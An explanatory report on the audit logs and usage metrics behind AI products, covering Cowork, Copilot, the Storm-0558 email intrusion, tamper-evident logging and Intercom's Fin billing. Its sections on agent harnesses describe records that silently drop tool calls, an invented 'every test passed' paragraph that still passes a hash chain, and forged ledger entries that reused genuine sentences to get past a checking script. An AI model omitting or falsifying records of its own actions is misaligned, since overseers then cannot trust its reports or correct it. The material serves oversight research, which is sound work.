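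Anthropic has a commercial interest in measuring how much people use Cowork. Its *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* offers customers figures for each user's activity and for daily, weekly and monthly active users, and suggests using them to decide "where to invest next". In the same announcement, Anthropic added events for files that Cowork reads or modifies and for actions it takes without manual approval, which matter more to a security team than to a salesperson.

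Other evidence also counts against concealment. Anthropic disclosed the gap and told the customers most likely to care about it to keep their regulated work out of Cowork, which would not have helped sales. The product was unfinished, and conversations stored on laptops are harder to collect than those on Anthropic's own servers. Leaving prompt text out of the event export protects employees' privacy, and Anthropic gains little from the omission because the events go to a system the customer chooses.

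The order in which Anthropic built these features is harder to interpret. Cowork's event export could send records off a laptop before Cowork sessions reached the audit record, so Anthropic in effect chose which kind of record to offer first. Sales may have influenced that choice, or the export may just have been easier to build. Neither privacy nor unfinished engineering explains why Cowork was on by default, since Anthropic could have left it off until an administrator had read the warning. Having a product on by default brings in more users, and here it did so before there was an audit record of their sessions. That is a commercial advantage, but no published evidence shows that it was the reason for the default.

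### Paid logs and the Storm-0558 intrusion

The best evidence of a commercial decision leaving a gap in an oversight record comes from email logs. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, with ties to the Chinese government, broke into email accounts at 22 organisations and more than 500 personal accounts. It used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and private experts, gives the fullest account in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

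The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its analysts had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual mailbox access in a log called MailItemsAccessed. The alert went off on 16 June 2023, a day after the first signs of trouble, and the department contacted Microsoft. The department had this log only because it had bought Microsoft's G5 government licence, which included a premium version of the Purview audit service. Few, if any, of the other victims had bought that licence.

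Having the log was not enough to catch the intrusion. The Board heard that few organisations analysed the log in detail because it is so large, and that smaller ones would struggle to do so. The State Department had three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access, and its staff investigated an alert even though it had produced false alarms before. So even if every victim had held the log, some would still have missed the intrusion as it happened, though they could have searched the log afterwards.

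The Commerce Department had no licence for Microsoft's premium logging, so Microsoft had not collected the premium log of its activity. Microsoft told the department on 23 June that the group had taken data two days earlier, but audit logs that Microsoft supplied later showed access from 6 June. When Commerce asked for the full history, Microsoft passed on some older records and network addresses and switched on the premium logging, which recorded events only from then on. Similarly, British investigators could not verify what Microsoft told them about earlier intrusions, because the victims there lacked the fuller logs.

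The Board recommended that selling detailed security logs as a paid extra "should stop." It also called for a minimum standard requiring cloud companies to log any access to a customer's business data, including their own access. They would give customers these logs for free and keep them for at least six months by default.

By then Microsoft had already begun to give standard customers more log data. On 19 July 2023, eight days after it first disclosed the intrusion, it announced in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* that it was moving detailed email-access logs and more than 30 other types of log data from the premium audit service to the standard one, and doubling the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days. A follow-up post from Microsoft lists MailItemsAccessed among the logs moved, along with records of sent mail, searches in email and SharePoint,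 and messages that people read or send in Teams. Premium customers kept a default retention of one year, extendable to ten, and faster bulk access to the data.

The changes began to reach customers in September 2023. In 2024, after a trial with a few agencies, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, announced that every civilian federal agency using Purview Audit would get the expanded logs, whatever its licence. CISA's director said in the July 2023 announcement that the agency and Microsoft had been working on the question for over a year, so the discussion began before the intrusion, though the intrusion may have made Microsoft act sooner.

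In this case, a commercial decision led directly to a gap in the records. Microsoft charged for the log and Commerce had not paid for it, so there was no record of what happened in Commerce's mailboxes. That much is clear without internal messages. But Microsoft's commercial interest was in selling the log, and that interest gave it no reason to make its email service look better than it was. The Board did not find that Microsoft wanted customers to miss intrusions.

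The obvious innocent explanation for the old charge is storage cost. The log is very large, and charging the few customers who use it spares the rest from paying for it. In its announcement, Microsoft mentions storage capacity as something customers have to consider, but does not give it as the reason for the charge. Microsoft later included the log at no extra cost, which suggests that it could afford the expense, although a company under government pressure may absorb a significant cost.

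Microsoft also lacked records that it needed itself. It had no logs showing how or when the group obtained the signing key, and it still did not know by the end of the Board's review. The intrusion may have begun before 15 May, the start date Microsoft published, because that date depended on logs kept for the standard 30 days. No sales interest explains these gaps, which fit better with the Board's broader finding that Microsoft had given security too low a priority.

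Microsoft still charges for Purview's audit entries about other companies' AI products, but not for entries about its own. A Microsoft post gives ChatGPT Enterprise, a Copilot competitor, as an example. The difference gives Microsoft a commercial advantage by making Copilot slightly cheaper to oversee than a rival. The charge may also reflect the expense of collecting records from products that Microsoft does not run. A customer who declines to pay has the same kind of gap in Purview that Commerce had in its email logs, unless the other vendor's own log can fill it.

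## Can a signed or tamper-proof log show that nothing is missing?

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) examines six claims that companies commonly make about their agents. One of them, "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof," combines two properties. A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the software wrote them, but it can still be incomplete. Copilot's audit log could have had integrity during the months when it lacked file names, because Microsoft's software left the names out when it wrote the entries.

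### Sealing a four-entry log

Suppose an agent opens a contract, edits it, emails it to an outside address and closes the task. Its harness, the software that runs the agent and calls its tools, logs each step as one entry. The harness can protect these entries with hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and it changes if the data changes. In a hash chain, the harness computes each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash, so the last hash depends on the whole log.

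In a toy version, a number represents each entry's content, and each entry's hash is the last two digits of (3 × the previous hash) + the entry's number. The first hash is 12. The second entry's number is 45, so its hash is 3 × 12 + 45 = 81. The third entry's number is 30, which gives 3 × 81 + 30 = 273, so its hash is 73.

| Entry | Content | Original hash | Hash if someone later changes 45 to 46 | Hash if the harness never records the email |
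|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens contract | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Edits contract | 45 | 81 | 82 | 81 |
| Emails contract | 30 | 73 | 76 | no entry |
| Closes task | 27 | 46 | 55 | 70 |

If someone changes the second entry from 45 to 46, anyone who recomputes the chain gets 82 where the log has 81. Finding other entries that give the same toy hashes would be easy, but real hash functions such as SHA-256 are designed to make that impractical.

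A person who can edit an entry may also be able to replace all the later hashes, which makes the log consistent again. Digital signatures make this harder. The harness signs the hashes with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. An intruder without the secret key cannot sign the new hashes, but the company can because it holds the key. An outside checkpoint guards against changes by the company too. The company gives the latest hash to someone else to keep, such as a customer or a timestamping service. If the customer has 46 on file, a log that now ends in 55 must have changed.

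In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested these protections on an artificial log of 10,000 events. They edited an event at each of ten positions, then repeated the test with deletions. A hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten changes in each test, missing only the change to the last event, because no later hash depended on it. The chain also failed whenever they made two internally consistent versions of the log, as a company might do to show different histories to different people. Checkpoints on a public blockchain exposed every such case. Recording and sealing an event typically took about 48 microseconds, and they estimated that publishing checkpoints for 100,000 events would cost $2.30.

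A checkpoint protects only the log entries made before it. In *CATP*, Zhou (2026) tested a 600-entry log with an outside checkpoint at entry 400. The checkpoint revealed the deletion when Zhou cut the log to 350 entries, but not when Zhou cut it to 550.

None of these protections helps if the harness never records the email. The hashes are then 12, 81 and 70, all correct. The signatures are valid, and the customer's checkpoint is also 70. An investigator sees only that the agent opened a contract, edited it and closed the task.

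People who design such logs have long acknowledged this limit. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, promised protection only for entries made before an attacker took over the machine. Kelsey warned in a 2006 email, quoted by Travis H. (2006) in *Interesting bit of a quote*, that such logs work only "if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written." Bindschaedler and colleagues call completeness an "explicit non-goal" of their system.

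*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) allows for a dishonest logger. In its design, separate programs send events to the logger, check that it has added them, and pass its signed hashes to auditors. An AI agent's harness usually both produces the events and writes the log, so no separate program would detect a missing event. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains that a reader can ask for proof that a particular record is in the log, but the reader has to know about the record first.

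An entry can also lose information before the harness seals it. Zhou found that software connecting his system to OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, joined the parts of a command with spaces, so two different commands could leave identical records. *Auditable Agents* (2026), an earlier paper that Zhao co-wrote, separately measures whether an action appears in the log and whether the entry has enough detail to reconstruct it. An entry showing that an agent queried a database, but not what it asked for, passes only the first test.

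### Why a claim is easier to refute than to support

Zhao and colleagues proved that sealing the records cannot close this gap. They start by requiring that a claim be specific enough to check, which rules out claims as vague as "Our agent is safe." Before anyone reads the records, the claim must name the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. An auditor can then find the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable.

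In this model, the audited party is the agent together with the team that runs it. It writes its own records and may leave out actions but never invents them. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter their records. A "world" is one possible history of the period, including the records it would leave. A decision rule is sound if it never marks a false claim as supported or a true claim as contradicted.

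Suppose the claim is that every email an agent sent had approval. In one case, the agent sends two emails, both approved. In another, it sends the same two plus an unapproved third, and leaves the third out of its log. The two logs are identical, so a rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

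If the audited party could always have committed one more violation without changing any independent record, no sound rule can ever return "supported" for the claim that no violation occurred. An unrecorded violation would make the claim false but leave the records the same. An auditor therefore needs coverage, meaning evidence that the records captured every relevant action. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints on the audited party's own entries don't provide it, because an event that never entered the log affects none of them.

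Refuting the claim is much easier than proving it. If the records show one email that the claim covers, and a complete list of approvals contains none for that email, the claim is false no matter how many other events are missing. A vendor's incomplete log can therefore be good evidence that its agent broke a rule, even though it cannot prove that the agent always followed the rule.

The assumption that the audited party never invents an action matters only when the log is used to refute a claim. If the party could invent entries, its log would be even weaker support for a claim, and a violation recorded only there might not have happened.

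Zhao and colleagues ask for proof and leave aside sampling, such as making known requests and checking that they appear in the log. If a deployer makes 300 known requests and finds them all, the log is probably losing fewer than 1% of events at random. If it were losing 1%, the chance of finding all 300 would be only about 5%. The test is much less informative about events that go missing for a particular reason. If the harness drops only failed actions and all 300 test requests succeed, the deployer will find every request and the log will appear complete.

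### Did a person approve every external email?

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented firm whose agent reads files and emails documents. The firm says that a person approves every external email. Zhao and colleagues narrow this claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Under the firm's policy, a person must approve the recipient and the exact attachment before the agent sends each email. The relevant records are the agent's own log, an authorisation server's list of approvals, and the mail gateway's list of deliveries.

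The agent's configuration shows that it has an approval step, but not what it sent in March, so the configuration alone can't confirm or refute the claim. For one email on 4 March, all three records agree on the recipient and attachment, and the server shows that a person approved both before the email was sent. That email followed the policy, but the claim covers all the emails.

On 6 March the agent emailed an attachment to a press address. The agent's log shows that someone confirmed the action in the chat window, and the gateway recorded the delivery, but the server has no record of an approval. If the server's list of approvals is complete, this one email contradicts the claim. The confirmation in the chat window doesn't count, because the agent's own interface wrote it and the policy requires an approval issued by the server. Even an approval on the server would not show what the person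 understood when giving it.

A third email has no approval in any surviving record, but the server's log for that hour was lost during a storage migration. An auditor therefore cannot determine whether the email was approved, and should report the lost log as a separate fault. A buyer deciding whether to renew might reasonably treat the loss as a bad sign, but the auditor should not report a violation, because the approval may have been recorded in the lost log.

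An agent's log can be signed and have an intact hash chain, yet list three emails where the email gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. The records do not show which. Without the gateway's list, there would be no sign of a discrepancy, and even that list could support the claim that no emails are missing only if the agent had no way to bypass the gateway.

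A legal duty to keep logs does not settle such questions. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, but Zhao and colleagues note that it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. One draft submitted to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, goes further by calling for evidence of agents' actions in which omissions can be detected.

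### Falsified logs with valid seals

The proofs show that omissions could go unnoticed, but not that they happen. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for omissions in real agent software. They first had AI models search the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The models, which had to quote the relevant code, found no such record. Three frameworks kept an add-only log, and one of those logs had a checksum, but the software computed the checksum itself. A model from a second company also found no record that an outsider could check this way, but the human reviewers did not check for one.

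Dai and colleagues then gave a programming agent called aider a hash chain and made it write false records. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a paragraph, which the model never wrote, reporting that every test had passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

They also found omissions that nobody had planted. They ran SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, exactly as released, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model. The records omitted 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, spread across 19 of the 28 runs. SWE-agent accepts one call per turn. When the model sent several at once, or included a setting that SWE-agent did not recognise, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for another and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This explains 35 of the 37 missing calls.

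The missing calls were mostly failed attempts, which SWE-agent discarded. Failures and retries are also what a vendor has least reason to record, but a rule about message format is enough to explain their absence here. The problem varied with the model, and Dai and colleagues found misleading gaps or labels in only 4 of 28 SWE-agent records made with Claude Sonnet 5. A company could therefore make its log less complete by switching models, without changing the code that writes the log. Most harnesses did much better than SWE-agent, which produced 31 of the 33 misleading records among the 365 unaltered ones they checked.

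### Can a careful reader notice?

Dai and colleagues tested whether readers can spot a false record. They copied 115 records and made one change to each copy, either removing something, rewriting something or adding something that never happened. Three AI models and a panel of 20 people then judged originals and altered copies without seeing the two side by side. Three people judged each copy, and the majority decided.

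| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Originals flagged | Share of flags that would be correct if 1 record in 10 were altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 18% |
| People | 37% | 10% | 30% |

The last column uses the detection and false-alarm rates to estimate the results of auditing 1,000 records, 100 of them altered. Gemini would catch 85 of the altered records but also flag about 376 unaltered ones. Claude would raise far fewer false alarms but miss half of the altered records.

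These results apply to careful changes. Dai and colleagues revised their method of altering records until another run of Claude, shown both versions, could not pick the altered one significantly more often than chance. Cruder changes would presumably be easier to notice.

Omissions were especially hard to detect. When Dai and colleagues asked Claude directly whether aider's records were faithful, it doubted 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. It also doubted 11 of the 14 records with an invented paragraph, the same number as for honest ones. Claude doubted all 14 of these, probably because the paragraph reported tests whose output appeared nowhere in the record. Better models may find more such clues. But if a record with an omission could also have come from an honest run, no reader can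 be certain that anything is missing.

The models understood the records well, correctly naming the programming fault in 74% to 91% of runs, but they overestimated how well the evidence supported their answers. Claude classified 87% of the passages it cited as resting on evidence other than the agent's own words. Under Dai and colleagues' rule, which counted even tool output saved by the harness as such evidence, only 69% did. The gap was far larger for Gemini (96% against 41%) and DeepSeek (94% against 48%).

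### Comparing the log with an outside ledger

Dai and colleagues had better results with a second writer, a component outside the harness's control that keeps its own record of the same events. Their test environment kept a ledger of every message between the harness and the model, every program the harness started and every file it changed. A script compared this ledger with the harness's record. Events missing from the harness's record were omissions, and entries in it with no match in the ledger were inventions or rewrites.

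The fairest test used comparison rules fixed before the runs. The script caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It reported missing messages in 15 of the 84, but SWE-agent had actually omitted those messages. Because the sample was small, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%.

In an earlier test, the script caught 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. After Dai and colleagues changed the rules to exempt more of the text that harnesses normally handle differently, it flagged one unaltered record. They later applied the fixed rules to two more harnesses, where the script caught 52 of 56 alterations and again raised no false alarms.

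They also gave an AI model the rules and the ledger and asked it to invent entries that would pass. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence passed. They changed one line of the script after the first round, and the revised version caught all 50 attempts in the second round.

A harness can mislead the model as well as the reader. In another experiment, the harness reported a failed test to the model as passed and wrote the same false result in its record. The message log also contained the false result, so comparing it with the record showed no discrepancy. The ledger's record of programs exposed all 11 of these false reports because it included the code that a test program returns when it fails.

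All this evidence comes from five harnesses and 14 programming tasks, each lasting at most seven minutes. The researchers created all the falsehoods except the faults in unmodified records, so their detection rates do not measure how often real logs are false. An office agent that works for hours across email, calendars and shared files could act in ways that this ledger would not record.

The experiment also depends on trusting whoever keeps the ledger, since they could rewrite it to hide an omission. Dai and colleagues partly addressed this by retrieving OpenAI's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the main test. The copies matched the ledger exactly. This check was independent because OpenAI had not written the harnesses. A company that sells both the model and the harness, and runs both on its own servers, would control both the ledger and the stored copies.

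Dai and colleagues show that software can leave out events without breaking a log's seal, and that an outside record can reveal the omission. They make no claim about the intentions of anyone who wrote the 16 frameworks, and their tests did not vary whether anyone stood to gain from a cleaner record. To use an outside record as a check on a vendor, a deployer needs one from a point the vendor does not control, such as the deployer's own mail gateway.

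## How does the choice of metric turn activity into a claim of value?

A complete and unaltered log can show that an employee asked Copilot to summarise a meeting, but not how much time the summary saved, if any. To turn the event into a claim of value, someone, usually the vendor, has to decide which events count and how much each is worth. Microsoft converts Copilot activity into hours and dollars for its dashboard. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, uses conversations with its AI agent, Fin, to calculate both a success rate and customers' bills.

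### Copilot Assisted Hours

According to Microsoft, its research, product and marketing teams developed the Copilot Assisted Hours metric together, using telemetry. They wanted to help business leaders tell whether Copilot was improving work, since 59% of the leaders in a Microsoft survey worried about how to quantify productivity gains from AI. People whose job is to promote Copilot therefore helped decide what counts as help from Copilot, though their involvement doesn't show that the metric is inflated.

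The metric adds up the hours assigned to three kinds of activity. A summary of an hour-long meeting counts as one hour, and each search or draft counts as six minutes. The dashboard then multiplies the total by an hourly wage, which Microsoft sets at $72 by default, to get "Copilot assisted value". Suppose a company's employees summarise 200 one-hour meetings in a month, each after it has ended, and make 1,000 searches and 500 drafts.

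| Activity | Number | Credit for each | Assisted hours | Assisted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summaries | 200 | 1 hour | 200 | $14,400 |
| Searches | 1,000 | 6 minutes | 100 | $7,200 |
| Drafts | 500 | 6 minutes | 50 | $3,600 |
| Total | | | 350 | $25,200 |

Meeting summaries make up 57% of the total, but Microsoft cites no study for them. For searches, it cites a study in which 163 office workers found information six minutes faster with Copilot. For drafts, it cites one in which 147 people wrote a blog post six minutes faster.

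Crediting a summary with an hour saved makes sense if an employee reads it instead of attending the meeting. If all the employees attended anyway and the summaries saved them no time, the total is only the 150 hours, or $10,800, credited to searches and drafts. If 50 of the 200 summaries replaced attendance, the total would be 200 hours, or $14,400, less the time it took to read them. A summary can also spare someone who attended from taking notes, but that rarely takes an hour. In *Quantifying Microsoft Copilot For Microsoft 365 Use Just Got Easier*, the research firm Forrester was sceptical that employees would rely on summaries instead of attending, and doubted that AI could be trusted to summarise a meeting's outcome unless the reader looked further.

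The counting rules make the meeting figure harder to interpret. Any prompt in Copilot's meeting pane counts as a summary. Someone who joins on time and asks a question 30 minutes into the meeting adds half an hour to the assisted hours, even though they attended all 30 minutes. The hours also add up across people. In an example from Microsoft's March 2025 documentation, ten people attend a one-hour meeting and each asks for a summary afterwards, which adds ten assisted hours to the dashboard.

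Searches and drafts have a similar problem because the metric counts attempts. An employee who needs three prompts to find a file is credited with 18 minutes, while a colleague who needs only one is credited with six. The metric also counts every prompt in the work version of Copilot Chat as a search. Microsoft's examples of such prompts include "How do you feel today, Copilot?", which would add six minutes and $7.20 under Microsoft's definitions.

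The metric can also understate Copilot's value. Microsoft says the six-minute figure for creating something is a broad estimate that probably undercounts the savings. If 50 of the 500 drafts were presentations that each saved an hour, the metric would count five hours saved instead of 50. Nobody can tell from the total whether the overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

### Assisted hours and saved hours

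Microsoft acknowledges these weaknesses in its documentation, where it calls the metric a "general estimate" and its multipliers "broad approximations". It promises to revise the method as research improves, and warns that Copilot is unlikely to be the only cause of any change on the dashboard.

The word "assisted" is cautious too, since Copilot may help someone throughout a one-hour meeting without making it any shorter. But multiplying assisted hours by a wage only makes sense if those hours were saved, or if the help was worth as much as an hour's work. Sanfilippo (2025), in *M365 Copilot Business Outcome Reports (Part 2)*, nonetheless described assisted value as the dollar value of the time saved. If an independent analyst who had worked at Microsoft for 14 years read it that way, a busy executive is likely to as well.

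A company can replace the $72 hourly wage with its own figure. At $40, the hypothetical month is worth $14,000. But Microsoft says the dashboard does not save the change, so the company must re-enter its figure each time someone opens it.

Microsoft has also encouraged customers to treat the metric as a target. It told leaders that "by working to increase your number" they would see benefits spread across the organisation and eventually reach profits. That may be true if the number rises because employees find more good uses for Copilot, but it also rises if they ask for summaries that nobody reads.

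To check the claim, an overseer would need to know whether each person attended the meeting they summarised, whether the summary was accurate, and whether employees used, corrected or discarded the drafts. According to the March 2025 documentation, the count of actions per user covers only the prompt, not later steps such as inserting a drafted email. The dashboard provides some of the missing information elsewhere, by reporting meetings attended and emails sent with Copilot's help. If employees generated 400 email drafts and sent 150 emails with Copilot, a manager could ask what happened to the other 250. The dashboard now also shows the share of positive ratings among users who rated Copilot's answers, and Microsoft suggests looking for groups with high use and low satisfaction. This is useful evidence against the product, although it excludes users who gave no rating.

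Microsoft's (2024) guidance for interpreting its Copilot dashboard lists seven measures, including meetings attended, emails sent and time spent double-booked. For each one, it suggests how Copilot might have improved work, whether the number rises or falls. More emails may mean that Copilot is helping people continue conversations, and fewer may mean that its clearer drafts need less follow-up. Either could be true, and the guidance tells readers to consider other causes, such as holidays or the end of a financial quarter. But a measure cannot test whether Copilot is worth buying if a rise and a fall are both read as support for it. Attendance figures could show whether Copilot's summaries replace meetings, but only if someone decides in advance what result would count against Copilot.

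Another Microsoft report compares each employee's habits in the four weeks before and after they started using Copilot. It can also compare users with non-users, but the two groups may have differed from the start if keen employees chose to use Copilot or managers gave licences to the busiest teams first. A company could draw a much firmer conclusion about attendance by giving its first licences to randomly chosen volunteers and comparing them with the volunteers still waiting.

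### A new definition raises past figures

In May 2025, Microsoft's customer notice *MC1085574* (2025) announced that assisted hours and assisted value "will increase, including for prior months". Microsoft was going to start counting meetings that employees looked up in Intelligent Recap, a Teams feature that automatically summarizes meetings. The March 2025 documentation had explicitly excluded them. Microsoft planned the change for June, but a later version of the notice in itelio's *(Updated) Copilot Dashboard* (2025) says the full release came in early December.

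Suppose that in the constructed month, employees also opened recaps of 100 one-hour meetings that they hadn't summarised. The new definition raises the month's assisted hours from 350 to 450 and its value by 29%, from $25,200 to $32,400, even though employees' work and the audit log are the same.

There is a good case for the new definition. If asking Copilot for a summary counts as help, reading one it has already prepared should probably count too. Microsoft told customers in advance, and it was right to recalculate past months, because changing only future ones would have made it look as if employees had suddenly started using Copilot more. But the change added more of the activity with the weakest evidence behind it, since someone who attended a whole meeting and opened the recap to check one date is now credited with the full hour. A manager who justified a purchase with the old figures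 would also need a saved copy of them to see how much of a later increase came from the new definition.

Microsoft's mistakes have also lowered the metric. From 6 September to 3 November 2025, a fault made the dashboard undercount summarised and recapped meetings, and Microsoft could not restore the lost data. A separate fault undercounted email drafts and email summaries from 1 June 2025 to 18 February 2026. That the email fault lasted more than eight months suggests Microsoft was not determined to inflate its figures. Assisted hours are also incomplete for customers who don't send Microsoft optional diagnostic data, so two companies with identical use can get different totals.

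Microsoft had no plans to disclose the missing file names in Copilot's audit log, but for the meeting fault it put notices in the product, gave the affected dates and offered customers another way to estimate assisted hours. It had a commercial interest in explaining why Copilot suddenly looked less useful, and none in announcing that its audit log had been incomplete. But customers could see the fall in assisted hours and would have asked about it, while almost nobody had noticed the missing file names. Different teams, following different rules, may also have made the two decisions. One pair of cases cannot show that the commercial interest explains the difference.

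### When silence counts as a resolution

Intercom charges for its AI agent, Fin, by outcome. Most outcomes cost $0.99, but Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin identifies a promising sales prospect, according to Sher in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, the company's guide for customers. The main outcome in customer support is a resolution, which costs $0.99. Intercom counts a resolution as "confirmed" if the person replies with something like "OK thanks" after Fin's last answer, and as "assumed" if they leave without asking for more help. For assumed resolutions, Fin's guide for companies that use another firm's helpdesk software specifies 24 hours without a reply.

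Suppose Fin handles 1,000 conversations in a month. In 300, the person confirms that the answer helped. In another 350, the person doesn't reply to the answer. The remaining 350 go to a human because the person asks for one or seems frustrated. The first two groups count as resolved, so Fin's resolution rate is 65% and the bill is 650 × $0.99 = $643.50.

If Fin failed to help 140 of the 350 silent people, it helped 510 people, or 51%. The company paid $138.60 for the 140 it didn't help, so each person helped cost $1.26 instead of $0.99. Counting only confirmed resolutions would give 30%, which would be too low because many satisfied people leave without saying so. If all the confirmations are sincere, the conversations alone show only that the true rate is between 30% and 65%.

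Several of Intercom's rules favour the buyer. If someone returns to the same conversation to ask for more help, even in a later billing period, Intercom removes the charge. If 40 of the 140 people did so, the bill would fall to $603.90 and the rate to 61%. Intercom charges at most once per conversation, and doesn't charge when Fin only answers a greeting, asks a clarifying question and gets no reply, or hands someone over because they seem frustrated. The buyer can set a spending limit. They can also open the individual conversations behind the charges, and so learn much more than a Copilot customer can from a total of assisted hours.

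But the refund depends on the person returning to the same conversation. If they phone instead, or give up and buy from a competitor, the conversation still counts as a resolution. Intercom says it charges when a frustrated person just leaves. It even charges after someone has asked for a human, if the buyer has set Fin to collect more information before a handover and the person stops replying at that point.

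"Outcome" is also broader than "resolution". Companies can write Procedures, or sets of steps for Fin to follow, that end by handing the person over to a human. Intercom charges $0.99 for that as well. If 100 of the 350 handovers had happened this way, the bill would be $742.50 for 750 outcomes, while the resolution rate would stay at 65%. Collecting the details of a complaint before a human takes over may well be worth a dollar, but the 100 extra outcomes would not be problems that Fin had solved.

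### Paying for answers that staff had to correct

Charging for assumed resolutions can also affect how a company treats its customers. In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, a post on Intercom's forum, bosbeest (2025) described working for a company that makes photo equipment for theme parks and museums. When the equipment fails, queues build up and the venue loses money. Staff who saw Fin give a wrong answer would step in immediately, and Intercom would count the conversation as an assumed resolution because the customer had not yet asked for a human. To avoid the charge, staff would have had to wait while a stressed customer tried useless instructions. During a server failure, bosbeest wrote, each quick reply to an affected customer cost the company about a dollar.

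According to bosbeest, Intercom said it had designed the rule to stop buyers from stepping in after every good answer to avoid paying. That concern is reasonable, because buyers would have a strong incentive to send a message if doing so cancelled the charge. Another participant suggested allowing these cancellations and investigating only companies that made unusually many. In May 2025, an Intercom support engineer agreed that stepping in to help a customer was good judgement and shouldn't be penalised, and passed the complaint on. In August 2026, a conversation still counted as resolved under Intercom's guide if one of the buyer's staff joined after Fin had answered and the customer hadn't asked for more help.

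This is one customer's account, so it doesn't show how often such charges occur, but Intercom's replies and published rules confirm that they can. The case also shows an advantage of using the same records for billing and oversight. The customer discovered the problem because it was paying for more resolutions than it could find, and a buyer with a flat monthly fee would have had less reason to look.

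An overseer would need the transcripts of the silent conversations, a record of when staff stepped in and what they corrected, and any later contact by phone or email. If they then reviewed a random sample of 100 of the 350 silent conversations and found that Fin had failed in 40, the overall share of people helped would probably be between 48% and 54%, rather than between 30% and 65%. The review would take perhaps a day or two.

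Even a confirmed resolution can include a wrong answer. If Fin wrongly tells a customer that their ticket is refundable, the customer may thank it and leave, and Intercom will record a confirmed resolution. An overseer looking for harmful answers therefore has to check some of the confirmed conversations too.

Intercom's categories also affect what reaches a company's own monitoring systems. Some companies connect Fin to their software so that it sends an automatic message whenever a conversation is resolved or escalated. If Fin asks a clarifying question and the person gives up, neither has happened, so it sends no message. Intercom tells these companies to search for conversations with no recorded result. The rule saves the buyer money and has an obvious technical reason, but someone who monitors only the messages will miss people who gave up because Fin couldn't understand them.

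### Counting tokens as work

Some companies have measured AI's value even more simply, by how much of it their employees use. Models read and write text in tokens, each about three-quarters of a word, and vendors often charge by the token. According to *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, executives were promoting high token use in spring 2026 as a sign of a good employee. Meta had an internal competition that rewarded it. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that produce tokens, said something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens.

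A token count is a worse measure of work than assisted hours, for which Microsoft at least tried to estimate the time saved by each action. Failed attempts add to the token count, so an agent that takes ten attempts to fix a program can look ten times as productive as one that succeeds immediately.

Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and tracked their token use on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which summarises reporting by the Financial Times. Some employees deliberately raised their token use by automating unnecessary tasks with MeshClaw, an internal tool for creating agents. "There is just so much pressure to use these tools," one told the Financial Times. Fortune (2026) also reported that employees were running trivial tasks to climb the rankings.

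Amazon then withdrew one of the leaderboards, Kirorank, which scored employees' activity on Kiro, a programming tool that Amazon sells. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. He said the leaderboard was well intended but had led to extra costs. heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* says that employees had created the ranking themselves, so it was not a scheme by Amazon's sales staff to promote Kiro.

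These accounts all rely on the Financial Times and its sources inside Amazon, and they don't say how many employees took part. Treadwell's remarks leave little doubt that some did. Those employees behaved much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts when an employer rewards one measurable part of a job, although here the reward was mostly status and relief from pressure. None of the reports involves assisted hours, but an employee could raise that number just as easily by opening recaps.

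By June 2026, companies had begun to limit AI use because of the cost. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were capping employees' use. In August, *Microsoft Tokenmaxxing King Spent $28,000 on AI in a Single Month* (Landymore, 2026) reported that one Microsoft employee had spent that amount in 28 days, before the company cracked down. A few months earlier, some executives would have taken such a bill as a sign of excellence. The bill is poor evidence of excellence and equally poor evidence of waste, because the employee may have produced something worth far more than $28,000. To judge either claim, a manager would need to know which tasks the employee used the tokens for, whether anyone wanted the results, and how much of the work other people had to redo.

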